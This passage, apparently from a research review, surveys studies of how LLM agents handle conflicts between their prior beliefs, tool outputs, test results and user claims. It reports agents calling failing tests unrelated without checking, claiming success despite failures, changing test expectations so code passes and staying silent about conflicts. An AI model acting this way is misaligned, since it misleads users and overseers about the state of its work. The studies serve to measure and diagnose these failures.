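The tool was more accurate than the agent's own judgment in all three groups, so following it was better than ignoring it. Wang and Vemuri argue that the agent should have been more selective. They calculated that choosing the best available answer for each paper would have raised accuracy by 12 to 22 percentage points. That standard is too demanding, because choosing the best answer every time requires knowing the correct answers in advance. The calculation also counts answers from the agent in the last column, which had a lookup tool that the agent with the neural network lacked.

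A better reason to criticize the agent is that it usually didn't check whether the prediction was reliable. It could request a second score from the tool that indicated when the prediction was likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases it made a single call and read only the predicted category. Its instructions were to consult its tools before answering, which explains the first call but not why it stopped there.

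Larger Qwen2.5 models deferred to the tool more. Average agreement with the tool was 60% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 97% for the 3-billion model and 98% for the 7-billion model. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, rarely managed to call the tool. These are small models from one family, so the trend may not continue in much larger ones.

The pattern also doesn't hold across model families. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, which are about the same size as the largest Qwen model, agreed with the tool on only 53% and 60% of papers. They would have been more accurate if they had always followed the tool, because they classified 32% and 36% of the papers correctly, while the tool alone got 49% right.

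## Whether agents notice a conflict and report it

A final answer doesn't show whether the agent noticed a conflict between its prior knowledge and the tool output. In the prime-number example, an agent might report 168 because it found the bug in its program or because it ignored the printed 169. An agent that reports 169 might have overlooked the conflict, or noticed it and decided to trust the program. A benchmark that grades only the final number gives both 168 cases the same score, and a user who reads only the final message can't tell them apart either.

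Some researchers therefore score the whole trajectory. They usually have another language model, called a judge, read the agent's messages and record where the agent recognized a problem, what it did next and what it told the user.

### Identify, solve and escalate

In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun and colleagues score three behaviors that they group under the name epistemic humility:

- **Identify:** the agent recognizes the conflict before its final message. It must name both sides of a disagreement, admit that evidence contradicted its own belief, or name a fact it couldn't find. "I should check this" doesn't count.
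- **Solve:** after recognizing a conflict, the agent makes another tool call and then finishes normally. This measures the attempt, not its success. A run fails if the agent repeats any call exactly or runs out of turns.
- **Escalate:** when the final answer is wrong, the final message tells the user about a specific conflict or alternative answer. "I don't know" and "please verify" don't count.

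Solve and Escalate are percentages, but Identify also penalizes false alarms. If *R* is the share of conflict runs that the judge flags, and *P* is the share of flagged runs that contain a conflict, the Identify score is 2PR / (P + R). This score depends on how many runs contain conflicts, which differs between agents.

Sun and colleagues looked for conflicts that arise during ordinary work, starting from the closed-book answers and "do you stand by it" checks described earlier. They kept the questions on which a model stood by an answer that differed from the reference, and used GPT-5 to exclude answers that differed only in wording, such as "USA" for "United States". The questions came from BrowseComp, GAIA (tasks for general assistants) and MoNaCo (questions that require many documents). As controls, they used questions from the same benchmarks on which the model was either firmly right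 or had no firm belief.

They also tested the agents on supplied conflicts, the prompts described earlier that contain two contradictory passages. For each of the five agents, the table shows accuracy with supplied passages and the number of GAIA questions on which the model was confident and wrong.

| Harness | Model | Passages agree | Passages contradict | GAIA conflict questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
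| ToolOrchestra | Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 39.0% | 3.0% | 93 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not tested | not tested | 11 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 58.4% | 3.2% | 49 |
| Qwen-Agent | Qwen3.5-9B | 65.0% | 4.0% | 11 |
| Qwen-Agent | Qwen3.5-27B | 60.0% | 6.5% | 13 |

Supplying contradictory passages lowered accuracy by 36 to 61 percentage points. The questions were the same in both conditions, so the passages must have caused the drop.

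The naturally occurring conflicts are harder to interpret because the conflict and control questions differ. GPT-5 scored 30.1% on MoNaCo's conflict questions and 50.2% on the controls, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 81.8% on GAIA's conflict questions and 56.0% on the controls. Some samples are also tiny. Sonnet answered 9 of GAIA's 11 conflict questions correctly, so its Escalate score of 50% there represents one of two wrong answers.

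Identify scores also depend on the share of conflicts in each model's sample. An agent that flagged a conflict in every GAIA run would score about 85% on Nemotron's questions but only 16% on Sonnet's, because most of Nemotron's questions involve conflicts and few of Sonnet's do. Nemotron's higher actual score, 57.3% against Sonnet's 22.0%, therefore does not by itself show that it is better at identifying conflicts.

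### Recognition without a warning

Claude Code showed the clearest gap between noticing and reporting on BrowseComp. Its Identify score was 90.0%, but its Escalate score was zero, so it did not tell the user about a specific conflict in any of its roughly 52 wrong answers. The judge automatically counted a bare name or number as containing no warning, so the agent's habit of answering briefly may explain some of the gap.

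The pattern was the opposite on supplied conflicts, where Nemotron scored 3.9% on Identify and 68.0% on Escalate. An agent can answer these questions in a single message, which leaves no earlier turn where the judge could find signs that the agent recognized the conflict. A low Identify score therefore doesn't show that the agent missed it.

GPT-5 scored zero on Identify for both GAIA and the supplied conflicts, but the judge may have seen little of its reasoning. Yang and colleagues could obtain only summaries of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT models, but had the Qwen models' reasoning in full. In their experiments, Qwen3-235B mentioned a conflict in its final reasoning in 96.0% of the interpreter runs where it adopted a small error. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite mentioned one in 62.8% of its available search summaries and never warned the user in those runs.

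Sun and colleagues also found that more accurate agents tended to escalate less often when they were wrong. The fitted escalation rate fell from about 38% at low accuracy to under 10% at high accuracy, based on at most 19 combinations of agent and benchmark. The agents differed in harness as well as model, and no experiment swapped models or harnesses to separate their effects, so the trend doesn't show that better models are less open about conflicts.

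In runs that ended with a wrong answer, mentions of the correct answer were most common in the first tenth of the run. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that agents find the relevant information early and fail to follow it up. But an agent may list the correct answer as one of several candidates without any reason to prefer it, so a mention doesn't show that the agent recognized the answer as correct.

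### Telling agents to report conflicts

To find out whether the models could report conflicts if told to, Sun and colleagues added a paragraph to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before its task. It told the agent to consider other conclusions, name any conflict and mention remaining uncertainty in its final answer. These are the results for four of the agents on MoNaCo's conflict questions:

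| Model | Escalate, before | Escalate, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 60.7% | 30.1% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 60.8% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 44.9% | 26.9% | 25.9% |
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 38.8% | 38.8% | 30.2% | 11.1% |

The first three models can evidently report conflicts, even though they usually don't. The instruction was less effective elsewhere. On BrowseComp, Sonnet's Escalate score rose only from 0% to 3.9%.

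Higher Escalate scores don't necessarily mean the warnings were useful. The measure covers only wrong answers, so an agent that attached a specific warning to every answer would score 100%, even though its users couldn't tell which answers to doubt. A fuller test would also count warnings on correct answers. The researchers didn't test whether the changes in accuracy could be due to chance.

### Loud and quiet faults

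An agent can only report a conflict that it notices. This is easier when the tool returns an error message, such as a notice that a request timed out. In a silent failure, the tool returns a normal-looking result that contains a wrong value. *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study in which models used a broken calculator, describes most tool failures as silent.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) compared loud and quiet faults in 1,920 trials. Six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated systems, including a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. In most trials, the software introduced a fault into only one tool call. The loud faults were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The quiet fault changed a number by 20–60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. A judge then read the call, its result and the agent's next message, without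 knowing whether there had been a fault.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 91.3% | 88.3–94.1% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 45.7–71.2% |
| Normal result, no fault | 26.8% | 17.8–36.5% |

The last row is a false-alarm rate. If agents raised false alarms at the same rate in the faulty trials, they actually noticed about 44% of the wrong values ((58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8)). The same calculation gives about 88% for error messages.

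Even a perfect agent might not have reached 100% on the quiet faults. A fuel level above the tank's capacity contradicts other information in the input, but a price that is 20% too high may not contradict anything the agent has seen. The models couldn't have learned the contents of these simulated accounts in training, so the trials mostly test whether agents notice inconsistencies within their input, not whether they keep to their prior knowledge when a tool output contradicts it.

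Three of the six models reasoned before answering, and Kraishan compared each with a model from the same family that did not. The reasoning models treated 9.3 percentage points fewer faults as problems, yet they changed their next action 10.4 points more often and were no better at completing the task. The judge counted only what an agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it was scored as having missed it. The difference in noticing was clearest for the Qwen pair and not significant for the DeepSeek pair. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning usually lowered adoption, so these results are weak evidence that reasoning makes agents less careful.

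Quiet faults hardly changed what the agents did to the simulated systems. Runs with a quiet fault reached the same end state as a fault-free run in 60.4% of trials, while two fault-free runs of the same task matched each other in 63.3%. This comparison does not count false statements to the user, such as when an agent reads a wrong balance and repeats it without changing the account.

Newer models have the same difficulty. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) selected 167 points in recorded e-commerce workflows where a value affected the result. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, histories that were identical except for the ending, which was the correct value, a plausible wrong one or an error. Depending on the model, agents noticed 21–34% of the wrong values and 47–59% of the errors. They completed 72–83% of tasks after a correct value, 51–56% after an error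 and 28–40% after a wrong value. These detection rates are lower than Kraishan's partly because *RITE* counted a problem as noticed only if the agent both mentioned it and acted on it.

Agents noticed 34.2% of wrong numbers but only 9.9% of categories that were too broad or too narrow. A wrong category often looks normal by itself. If a profile tool lists "blockchain" as a user's interest, for instance, an agent can recognize the mistake only if it also considers that the user mainly watches local football.

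Noticing a wrong value didn't always lead to a repair. Agents that noticed one completed 65.5% of tasks when they called the same tool again and 38.7% when they didn't. In this experiment, repeating the original call was guaranteed to return the correct value, which wouldn't happen with a permanently broken tool. Even so, about a third of the runs with a repeated call failed. In one, the agent recovered the correct timestamps but redefined the period the user had asked about and chose the wrong comment. The Solve measure also has a weakness, because it counts an exact repeat of a call as a failure even when repeating the call is the best way to check a result.

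### Silent recovery

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes what happens when one tool output is false and later ones are correct. The researchers started with runs in which agents had answered HotpotQA questions successfully. In each run, they replaced one tool output that the answer depended on with a false one, then let the agent continue from there with working tools.

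In 3,175 altered runs on three models, agents usually recovered, with 87.5% of the judged runs still ending in the correct answer. In 54.8% of the judged runs, the agent reached the correct answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong, so about 63% of the recoveries were silent. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71–78%. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence but usually missed fluent false evidence.

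An agent that answers correctly despite a false tool output may have found the answer on another page or remembered it, without examining the false output and rejecting it. Choosing runs that had already succeeded made both possibilities more likely. If the agent doesn't report the false output, the user who gets the correct answer isn't harmed, but the tool's operator remains unaware of the fault.

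These results are compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that agents adopted plausible false search answers 68.0% of the time, because every search in that experiment returned false results. Suppose an agent starts undecided between two answers, and each result multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by five. After one false result and two correct ones, as with a temporary glitch, the odds are 5 to 1 in favor of the correct answer. After three false results, as with a persistent bug, they are 125 to 1 in favor of the wrong one. In both experiments, agents often said nothing about the problem.

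### How reliable the judges are

People don't always agree on whether an agent has recognized a conflict. Sun and colleagues had three annotators label 50 intermediate turns for Identify and 50 final answers for Escalate. The annotators saw the same text and instructions as the GPT-5 judge.

| | Annotators agree with each other | Judge agrees with the majority | Judge's agreement corrected for chance |
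|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | 76.0% | 70.0% | 0.41 |
| Escalate | 85.3% | 72.0% | 0.43 |

The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Values just above 0.4 indicate modest agreement. The sample deliberately included difficult cases, so agreement may be better across the full set of runs. Even so, an Identify or Escalate score can easily be off by several points, so small differences between agents mean little.

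Two other judges, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2, agreed with GPT-5 on 86–92% of the Identify and Escalate labels. This agreement is less reassuring because only 11–14% of the labels were positive, so two judges who nearly always answered "no" would also agree most of the time. Sun and colleagues say that the other two judges were stricter than GPT-5 and that using them would therefore only lower the scores. But their counts, as worded, imply that Sonnet 5 was more lenient, with 1,334 cases in which GPT-5 found no recognition and only 915 for Sonnet 5. If those are counts of cases in which the judges did find recognition, the claim holds.

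Kraishan's judge had an easier task, since it read one call and one reply instead of a long run. It agreed with a human coder on 85.9% of 92 trials, with a kappa of 0.69. An earlier scheme also separated agents that acknowledged a problem from those that explained it away, but its kappa was only 0.47, so Kraishan dropped the distinction. The fault-free trials provide a further check, because a judge that finds problems too readily will inflate the rates for faulty and fault-free trials alike. The 32-point gap between loud and quiet faults is therefore more trustworthy than either rate alone.

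## Coding and research agents that set aside correct results

Most of the experiments described so far tested whether models accept incorrect tool outputs. Rejection of correct outputs is harder to produce in an experiment, so researchers mostly look for it in records of agent runs, especially runs in which an agent writes software that fails a test.

When a coding agent's test fails, the result contradicts the agent's prior belief that its code works. If the test is sound and the agent leaves the faulty code in place, it has wrongly rejected the result. The agent may declare the failure unrelated to its work, change the value that the test expects, or report success without mentioning the failure. It may also redo by hand a calculation that a program has already done. Each of these actions is sometimes right, so counting them does not show how many errors agents make.

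An agent's belief about its code also differs from parametric knowledge, because it depends on the task description and everything the agent has done so far as well as the model's weights. Records of runs don't separate these influences.

### Failures that agents call unrelated

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten coding agents 73 tasks based on the histories of real software projects. In each task, the agent builds one feature in 2 to 10 stages. For example, it first adds a command that starts a run, then one that starts a run and waits for it to finish, then support for file input. The agent works in one continuous session, building each stage on its code from the previous one. Hidden tests check the new behavior after every stage, but the agent doesn't see the results, so it has to rely on tests it runs itself.

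Ten agents working on 263 stages produced 2,630 results. The agent's last test passed in 73.8% of them and failed in 367 (14.0%). In 321 of those 367 failures (87.5%), the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had already existed.

An agent can check whether its changes caused a test failure by running the same test on the code as it stood when the stage began. If the test fails there too, the changes didn't cause the failure. Agents ran this check before dismissing the failure in only 23 of the 321 cases (7.2%). Hunyuan 4 Preview, a model from the researchers' employer, Tencent, dismissed the failure in 44 of 46 stages and ran the check in 5.

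Three language models assigned these labels by majority vote. One of the researchers labeled a sample without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with them in 41 of 44 cases on whether an agent had evidence for dismissing a result.

The agents' claims may have been true even though the checks were missing. The next table compares how often the hidden tests of the new behavior passed after a self-test passed and after one failed.

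| Model | After a passing self-test | After a failing self-test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.5% | 46.4% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 52.6% | 41.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.5% | 32.4% |
| All ten agents | 52.7% | 45.2% |

A failing self-test at the end of a stage was therefore weak evidence that the new feature was broken, multiplying the odds by only about 1.2. This is partly because agents had probably already fixed the failures they took seriously, leaving mainly those they considered harmless. The percentages also cover only the new behavior, and some of the dismissed tests may have exposed damage to older functions.

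A failure that predates a stage can still be the agent's fault, because each stage starts from the agent's own earlier code. Wang and colleagues traced 72.9% of failed later stages at least partly to defects from earlier ones. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. If a test already fails on the starting code, the agent's latest changes didn't cause that failure, but its earlier work may have.

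Dismissed test results can explain only a small part of the agents' failures. Of the 1,304 stages that failed the hidden tests for new behavior, about 15% ended with a failing self-test. About 70% ended with a passing one, so in those stages the agent's last test showed no failure to dismiss.

### Failures that remain in the log

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, searched agents' own test outputs for failures that hidden tests later confirmed. Their benchmark consists of chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the previous ones. They sampled 300 requests from earlier runs of five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, where the agent had submitted its code as complete but the code failed the hidden tests. They then searched the commands and outputs with fixed text-matching rules.

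In at least 43 of the 300 cases (14.3%, 95% interval 10.8–18.8%), the agent's output named a test that later failed in grading, and the last mention of that test still reported a failure. The true number may be higher because agents often print only a summary of their test results, and the records keep at most 50 names of failing tests per request.

However, tests with the same name aren't always identical. Some hidden tests are rewritten versions of tests the agent can see, so the two versions may fail for different reasons. The count also doesn't distinguish an agent that read the failure and dismissed it from one that overlooked it.

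For comparison, Cuadron and Gupta sampled 300 submissions that passed the hidden tests:

| What the agent did or saw | Failed submissions | Successful submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ran tests | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Saw a test fail at some point | 76.7% | 62.3% |
| Last test run passed | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Claimed success at the end | 79.3% | 69.7% |

Failures along the way are common even in successful work, so what matters is whether the agent resolved them. As in *FEATUREARC*, most of the failed submissions followed a passing test run. In a larger count of 55,487 submissions by ten models, 8.3% of those that followed a passing test run failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions.

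A failure that an agent dismisses isn't necessarily the cause of a bad result. In one run, GPT-5.6 was working on *cleo*, a Python library for command-line programs, and had to make three ways of defining a command work together. It reported that the tests passed apart from two "preexisting unrelated progress-rendering failures". The hidden tests it failed covered a behavior that it had added in the previous request and had now broken, which was unrelated to progress rendering.

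The agent had looked for earlier behavior to preserve. It found that the functions were new in the latest commit (a saved set of changes) and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". Each request in this run started a new conversation, so the agent had no record of having written those functions on request. The relevant evidence it set aside was existing code, not a failed test.

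### A changed expectation that was probably right

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that at first looks like a clear case of an agent wrongly rejecting a correct result. MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) to find dates in log lines that contain an IP address (the numerical address of a computer). The agent interpreted the task to mean that no letter or digit may directly touch the address.

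1. The agent wrote a pattern and tested it on 33 examples. It passed 32 and failed one, in which a space came before the address. The agent had expected no match, but the pattern found the date.
2. The agent wrote, "The test expectation was wrong", because a space is not a letter or digit.
3. It ran more tests and found another mismatch, this time with a hyphen before the address. It decided that hyphens and underscores were allowed too.
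4. It wrote a new set of tests with different expected values, and all 39 passed.
5. It declared the task finished, and the benchmark's grader failed the pattern.

The agent seems to have been right to change those test expectations, because a space and a hyphen are neither letters nor digits. The pattern failed for a different reason. It required the date to come after the address, so it missed lines in which the date came first. The tests shown in the published record all put the address first.

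The same model fixed this fault in two other runs. In one, after the harness rejected its first attempt to finish, the agent tested the pattern on a line with the date first and saw that it matched nothing. In the other, a second model acting as a reviewer tested such a line and reported the result. Both times, the agent accepted the evidence, repaired the pattern and passed. Zhang and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show how often agents are right or wrong to change their expectations.

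When an agent writes both the code and the expected value, a failing test shows only that the two disagree, and either could be wrong. Mistaken expectations can also let faulty code pass. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the code passed the agent's own tests, which covered every requirement, but failed the hidden tests. In 34 of them, the specifications stated the first hidden-test expectation that the code failed to meet, and in another 12 they implied it. In these cases, the agents had the information to write correct tests but had missed or misread it.

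### Recomputing a program's result

*CoRT* (2025) describes a different form of distrust. Reasoning models that had a Python interpreter for mathematical problems frequently rechecked its results by hand. The paper calls this "code result distrust" and considers the extra calculations unnecessary.

A model that recounts the primes by hand after a correct program has printed 168 wastes effort, but it wrongly rejects the result only if it then reports a different number. A model can also recheck a result and still trust the tool too much. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, two Qwen3 models often had the correct value in their reasoning but still reported the interpreter's false one.

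To discourage rechecking, the *CoRT* researchers wrote hints by hand into solutions to 30 competition problems. They also sampled many more solutions and discarded those that had a wrong final answer, delayed using the interpreter or showed distrust of its results. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the combined 830 examples. Discarding solutions that show distrust could also remove useful examples in which a check by hand uncovers a faulty program.

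### Research agents that don't state a change of belief

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) compares a scientific research agent that plans its work freely with one that must follow a protocol. The protocol requires the agent to record its initial confidence in each hypothesis and tie every change in that confidence to a specific piece of evidence.

The free-planning agent always followed a hypothesis with a test, and followed a test with evidence 61% of the time. After collecting evidence, it moved on to more hypotheses or tests without ever stating a belief and revising it. It may still have revised its beliefs, since its next hypothesis could reflect that evidence. The paper claims only that it is difficult to trace which evidence changed which belief.

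*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses a label, "commitment", that comes closer to wrong rejection. Annotators can infer a commitment from an agent's actions if the agent has settled on an answer without full support and is refusing to revise it. They can apply the other labels only to things explicitly present in the text of the agent's records.

An agent that commits to an answer without full support hasn't always rejected a correct result, because there may be no result that contradicts the answer. To count wrong rejections, an annotator would also have to find a contrary result in the record and establish that it was correct.

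### Other explanations

An agent may set aside a result because it is relying on its prior answer, but there are other possible causes, such as a test that is itself wrong. Cuadron and Gupta had language models look for the causes of 4,787 failed requests, and the models attributed 795 (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. These labels are only a rough guide, because two such judges agreed on just 55% of the labels in an earlier sample. The hidden tests are not the ones that agents dismissed, but they show that tests taken from real projects can be unfair.

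Agents can also make errors by trusting a test too readily. In a project called *lkml*, one request required the program to write a name followed by a space and an opening brace, but two older tests still expected a colon after the name. Two requests later, Claude Fable 5 was adding an unrelated function when it saw these tests fail. It set its changes aside and confirmed that the tests failed without them, a check that agents in *FEATUREARC* usually skipped. It then added the colon so that all the tests would pass, which broke the behavior that the earlier request had specified.

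Another possibility is that training rewards models for finishing. If developers reward a model whenever a grader accepts its work, the model may learn to end a run with a confident claim, whatever the log contains. Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on this. They had the harness reject agents' attempts to finish, and agents typically continued for another 12 to 19 steps after a rejection worded as a user message. Depending on the version, such rejections raised average accuracy on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by 2.1 to 6.0 percentage points from a baseline of 55.1%. Stopping too early therefore explains some failures, but most remained when agents worked longer.

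Agents sometimes accept a failed test and keep working. On a task about canceling programs that run at the same time, GLM-5.2 called a failed test "a real failure, not a test bug" and changed its code. A reviewer found that the fault remained after the change, and the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent finished fixing it.

An agent might also miss a result in a long record. This can't explain the 321 dismissals in *FEATUREARC*, because an agent must notice a failure before it can call it unrelated, but it might explain some of the 43 cases that Cuadron and Gupta found. However, the length of the record had fairly small effects on overall success in both studies. In *FEATUREARC*, success rates differed by 5 to 6 points between stages in which the harness had shortened the earlier conversation and similar stages in which it had not. They differed by 47.6 points between stages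 that followed a passed stage and those that followed a failed one. When Cuadron and Gupta restarted three models in a new conversation on the same faulty code, failure rates on the next request changed by between −1.2 and +4.1 points, so a fresh start didn't help much, if at all.

Finally, models may be poor at recognizing faulty code, even when they haven't already given an answer of their own. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to review 2,180 implementations each, half of them wrong, without saying who wrote them. Seven models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Agents that judge code this badly will submit faulty work even if they give their prior answers no special weight.

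### Data that could separate the explanations

Researchers could restart recorded runs at the point where a correct test fails, keep the failure the same and change one other thing:

| Change to the run | Explanation supported if dismissals become rarer |
|---|---|
| Tell the agent that another developer wrote the code | The agent favors its own earlier answer |
| Allow more time and state that an unfinished result is acceptable | The agent is inclined to finish |
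| Move the failure to the end of the record | The record buried the result |
| Add proof that the test matches the specification | The agent doubted the test |

Like trials of remedies, the experiment should include both runs in which the test is right and runs in which it is wrong. Developers could study the effect of training by running the same cases on versions of a model from before and after it was rewarded for completing tasks.

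None of these changes would isolate the effect of parametric knowledge. To do that, researchers could repeatedly ask the model closed-book what the program should return for the test input. If agents dismissed correct tests more often when the model had consistently given the same wrong answer, this would be good evidence that they were relying on prior knowledge.

Researchers could use the existing records to find out how many of the failures really existed before each stage, by running the 321 dismissed tests on the code from which that stage started. They would then have to check which of those failures came from the agent's own work in earlier stages.

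## User claims that contradict the records in customer service

A customer-service model has to weigh the customer's account as well as its own expectations and what its tools return, and all three can conflict. Suppose a customer asks for a refund and writes that they canceled the order yesterday, but the order record shows "delivered". The customer placed the order only two days ago and deliveries normally take about a week, so the model would have expected the order to be in transit.

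The model learns general expectations from training, such as how long deliveries take, but nothing about a particular customer's order. The main conflict is therefore between two parts of its input, the customer's message and the tool output. The record is usually the better source because the store's systems update it as events happen, while the customer may be mistaken or dishonest. But a scanning error or a late update can make the record wrong, and an unexpected status is a reason to suspect either problem.

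By Bayes' rule, a delivery record is stronger evidence against a customer's claim to have canceled an order if the order would otherwise probably have arrived by then. Suppose 70% of customers who say they canceled an order really did, and the store wrongly marks 2% of canceled orders as delivered. If an order marked as delivered is two days old, and only 5% of uncanceled orders arrive that quickly, the customer's claim is still about 48% likely to be true. If the order is two weeks old and 95% of uncanceled orders would have arrived by then, the probability falls to about 5%.

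### Four ways to respond

The agent in this example has four options:

- **Accept:** it pays the refund. If the record is right, the customer keeps both the goods and the money.
- **Refuse:** it follows the record. If the record is wrong, the customer pays for an order they canceled.
- **Check:** it looks up the carrier's tracking data or the cancellation log, or asks the customer for the confirmation email.
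- **Escalate:** it passes the case to an employee, with both versions of events.

For the two-day-old order, the agent should check the tracking data, because the odds are about even and the data would probably settle the question. For the two-week-old order, it could reasonably refuse, as long as it tells the customer what the record shows and how to dispute it. Escalation makes sense when no tool can settle the matter or company policy reserves the decision for a person. Escalating takes up an employee's time, so an agent that escalated every disagreement would be of little use.

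### How researchers simulate customers

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a benchmark that several later ones extend. Its retail part has 115 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and a smaller part covers an airline. A run goes as follows:

1. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one task it is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair.
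2. The agent talks to the customer and uses tools to read or change the database. The customer can't see the tool calls.
3. A written policy restricts the agent. For example, it may exchange an order only if the status is "delivered".
4. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the one acceptable final state and checks that the agent's messages contained the required facts. The run passes only if both are right.

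Yao and colleagues also measure reliability with pass^k, the probability that *k* separate runs of a task all succeed. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An agent that succeeds in six of eight runs has a pass^1 of 75%, but a pass^2 of about 54% and a pass^4 of about 21%.

The final database shows little about how an agent handled a false claim. If the right outcome is to leave an order unchanged, an agent that compared the claim with the record can get the same score as one that overlooked the request. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can pass without the agent asking for the confirmation the policy requires. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, points out that a database check alone would also miss an unauthorized disclosure.

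The benchmark also treats the database as correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the database as containing the ground-truth information about customers' accounts and orders. An agent can therefore lose points for believing a customer over the record, but not for trusting a record that is wrong.

The successor τ²-bench adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). The agent must guide the customer in using them, as in real technical support, so it depends more on what the customer reports. A later extension, *τ-Knowledge* (2026), covers banking and makes the agent search for the policy in about 700 documents. In July 2026, *Learning on the Job* (2026) cited published results in which leading models completed around 25% of banking tasks in a single run, and about 40% when the prompt contained the key documents. These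 scores cover whole tasks and don't separately measure how agents handle false claims.

Faults in the tasks make the scores less reliable. Despite revisions, τ-bench still contains tasks that are unsolvable or have no single correct outcome, according to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark. Simulated customers can also depart from their instructions. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) treats it as a critical fault if a customer who is supposed to exchange two items says only one needs exchanging. Without such a check, an agent that believed the customer could lose points for the simulator's mistake.

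### Customers who give false details

*KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks designed so that the user is wrong. In 93 retail tasks, the customer gives the email address of a real account with a name that doesn't match it. The agent must point out the mismatch before it reveals or changes anything. In 74 personal-assistant tasks, the user asks the agent to rely on an outdated contact record. In another 71 tasks, the user makes a false statement about the world, such as saying that sushi comes from Korea when asking for the import tariff on it.

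The table shows the share of tasks that six of the nine models handled correctly, as checked by people.

| Model | False fact | Mismatched name | Outdated contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.6% | 38.0% | 67.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53.5% | 62.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.1% | 73.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.9% | 50.5% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18.3% | 65.2% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.0% | 50.5% | 79.7% |

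A model's score on one kind of task poorly predicts its score on another. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences in score aren't meaningful. Every task contains a conflict, so an agent that suspected every customer could do well, and the scores don't show how often agents would inconvenience honest customers.

Some of the failures look like sycophancy. GPT-5.1 first recognized that a phone number marked "Not in Use" had expired, but used it after the user insisted. The failures to notice mismatched names seem to have a different cause. Agents missed the mismatch about equally often whether the false name resembled the email address or was unrelated to it, which suggests that they never compared the two.

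### Claims that the record in hand can refute

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested user claims that an agent can easily check. One request was "Cancel the order for Wei Zhang. It has not shipped." The claim was true in some runs. In others, the search result for the order included "shipment_count: 1", so the order had shipped. The other 15 requests had the same structure. In one, the user asked the agent to delete a folder and said it was empty.

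The researchers start from presupposition theory, a branch of linguistics that studies what a request takes for granted. Under their standard, an agent may act only if every claim behind the action meets one of these conditions:

- The agent has seen evidence that the claim is true.
- The agent has asked the user about it, and the user's answer has settled it.
- The agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

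The actions in this test were permanent and the user sent only one message, so an agent that found a false claim should have stopped and asked.

Zhao and colleagues ran each request with and without the sentence containing the claim. These are averages for 27 agents, all built on models older than the newest Claude and GPT releases, that normally carried out the request when the claim was true:

| | User states the claim | User doesn't state it |
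|---|---|---|
| Agent acts when the record agrees | 94.6% | 83.5% |
| Agent acts when the record disagrees | 27.8% | 66.6% |
| Agent looks up the details when the record disagrees | 42.4% | 12.9% |

When the user said that an action was safe, agents took it more often only if the claim was true. When the claim was false, stating it made agents act much less often and look up the details about three times as often, so they seem to have treated the claim as something to check. A simple account of sycophancy would instead predict that agents act more often in both cases.

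This doesn't necessarily mean that the agents distrusted the user. An agent that stops because the user's reason has turned out to be false is still trying to do what the user wants, which it can infer partly from the claim. A person who says "Delete the folder" may be happy to lose the one file in it, but a person who adds "It is empty" probably doesn't know about the file. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't count it as an error when an agent carries out a request that didn't include the claim.

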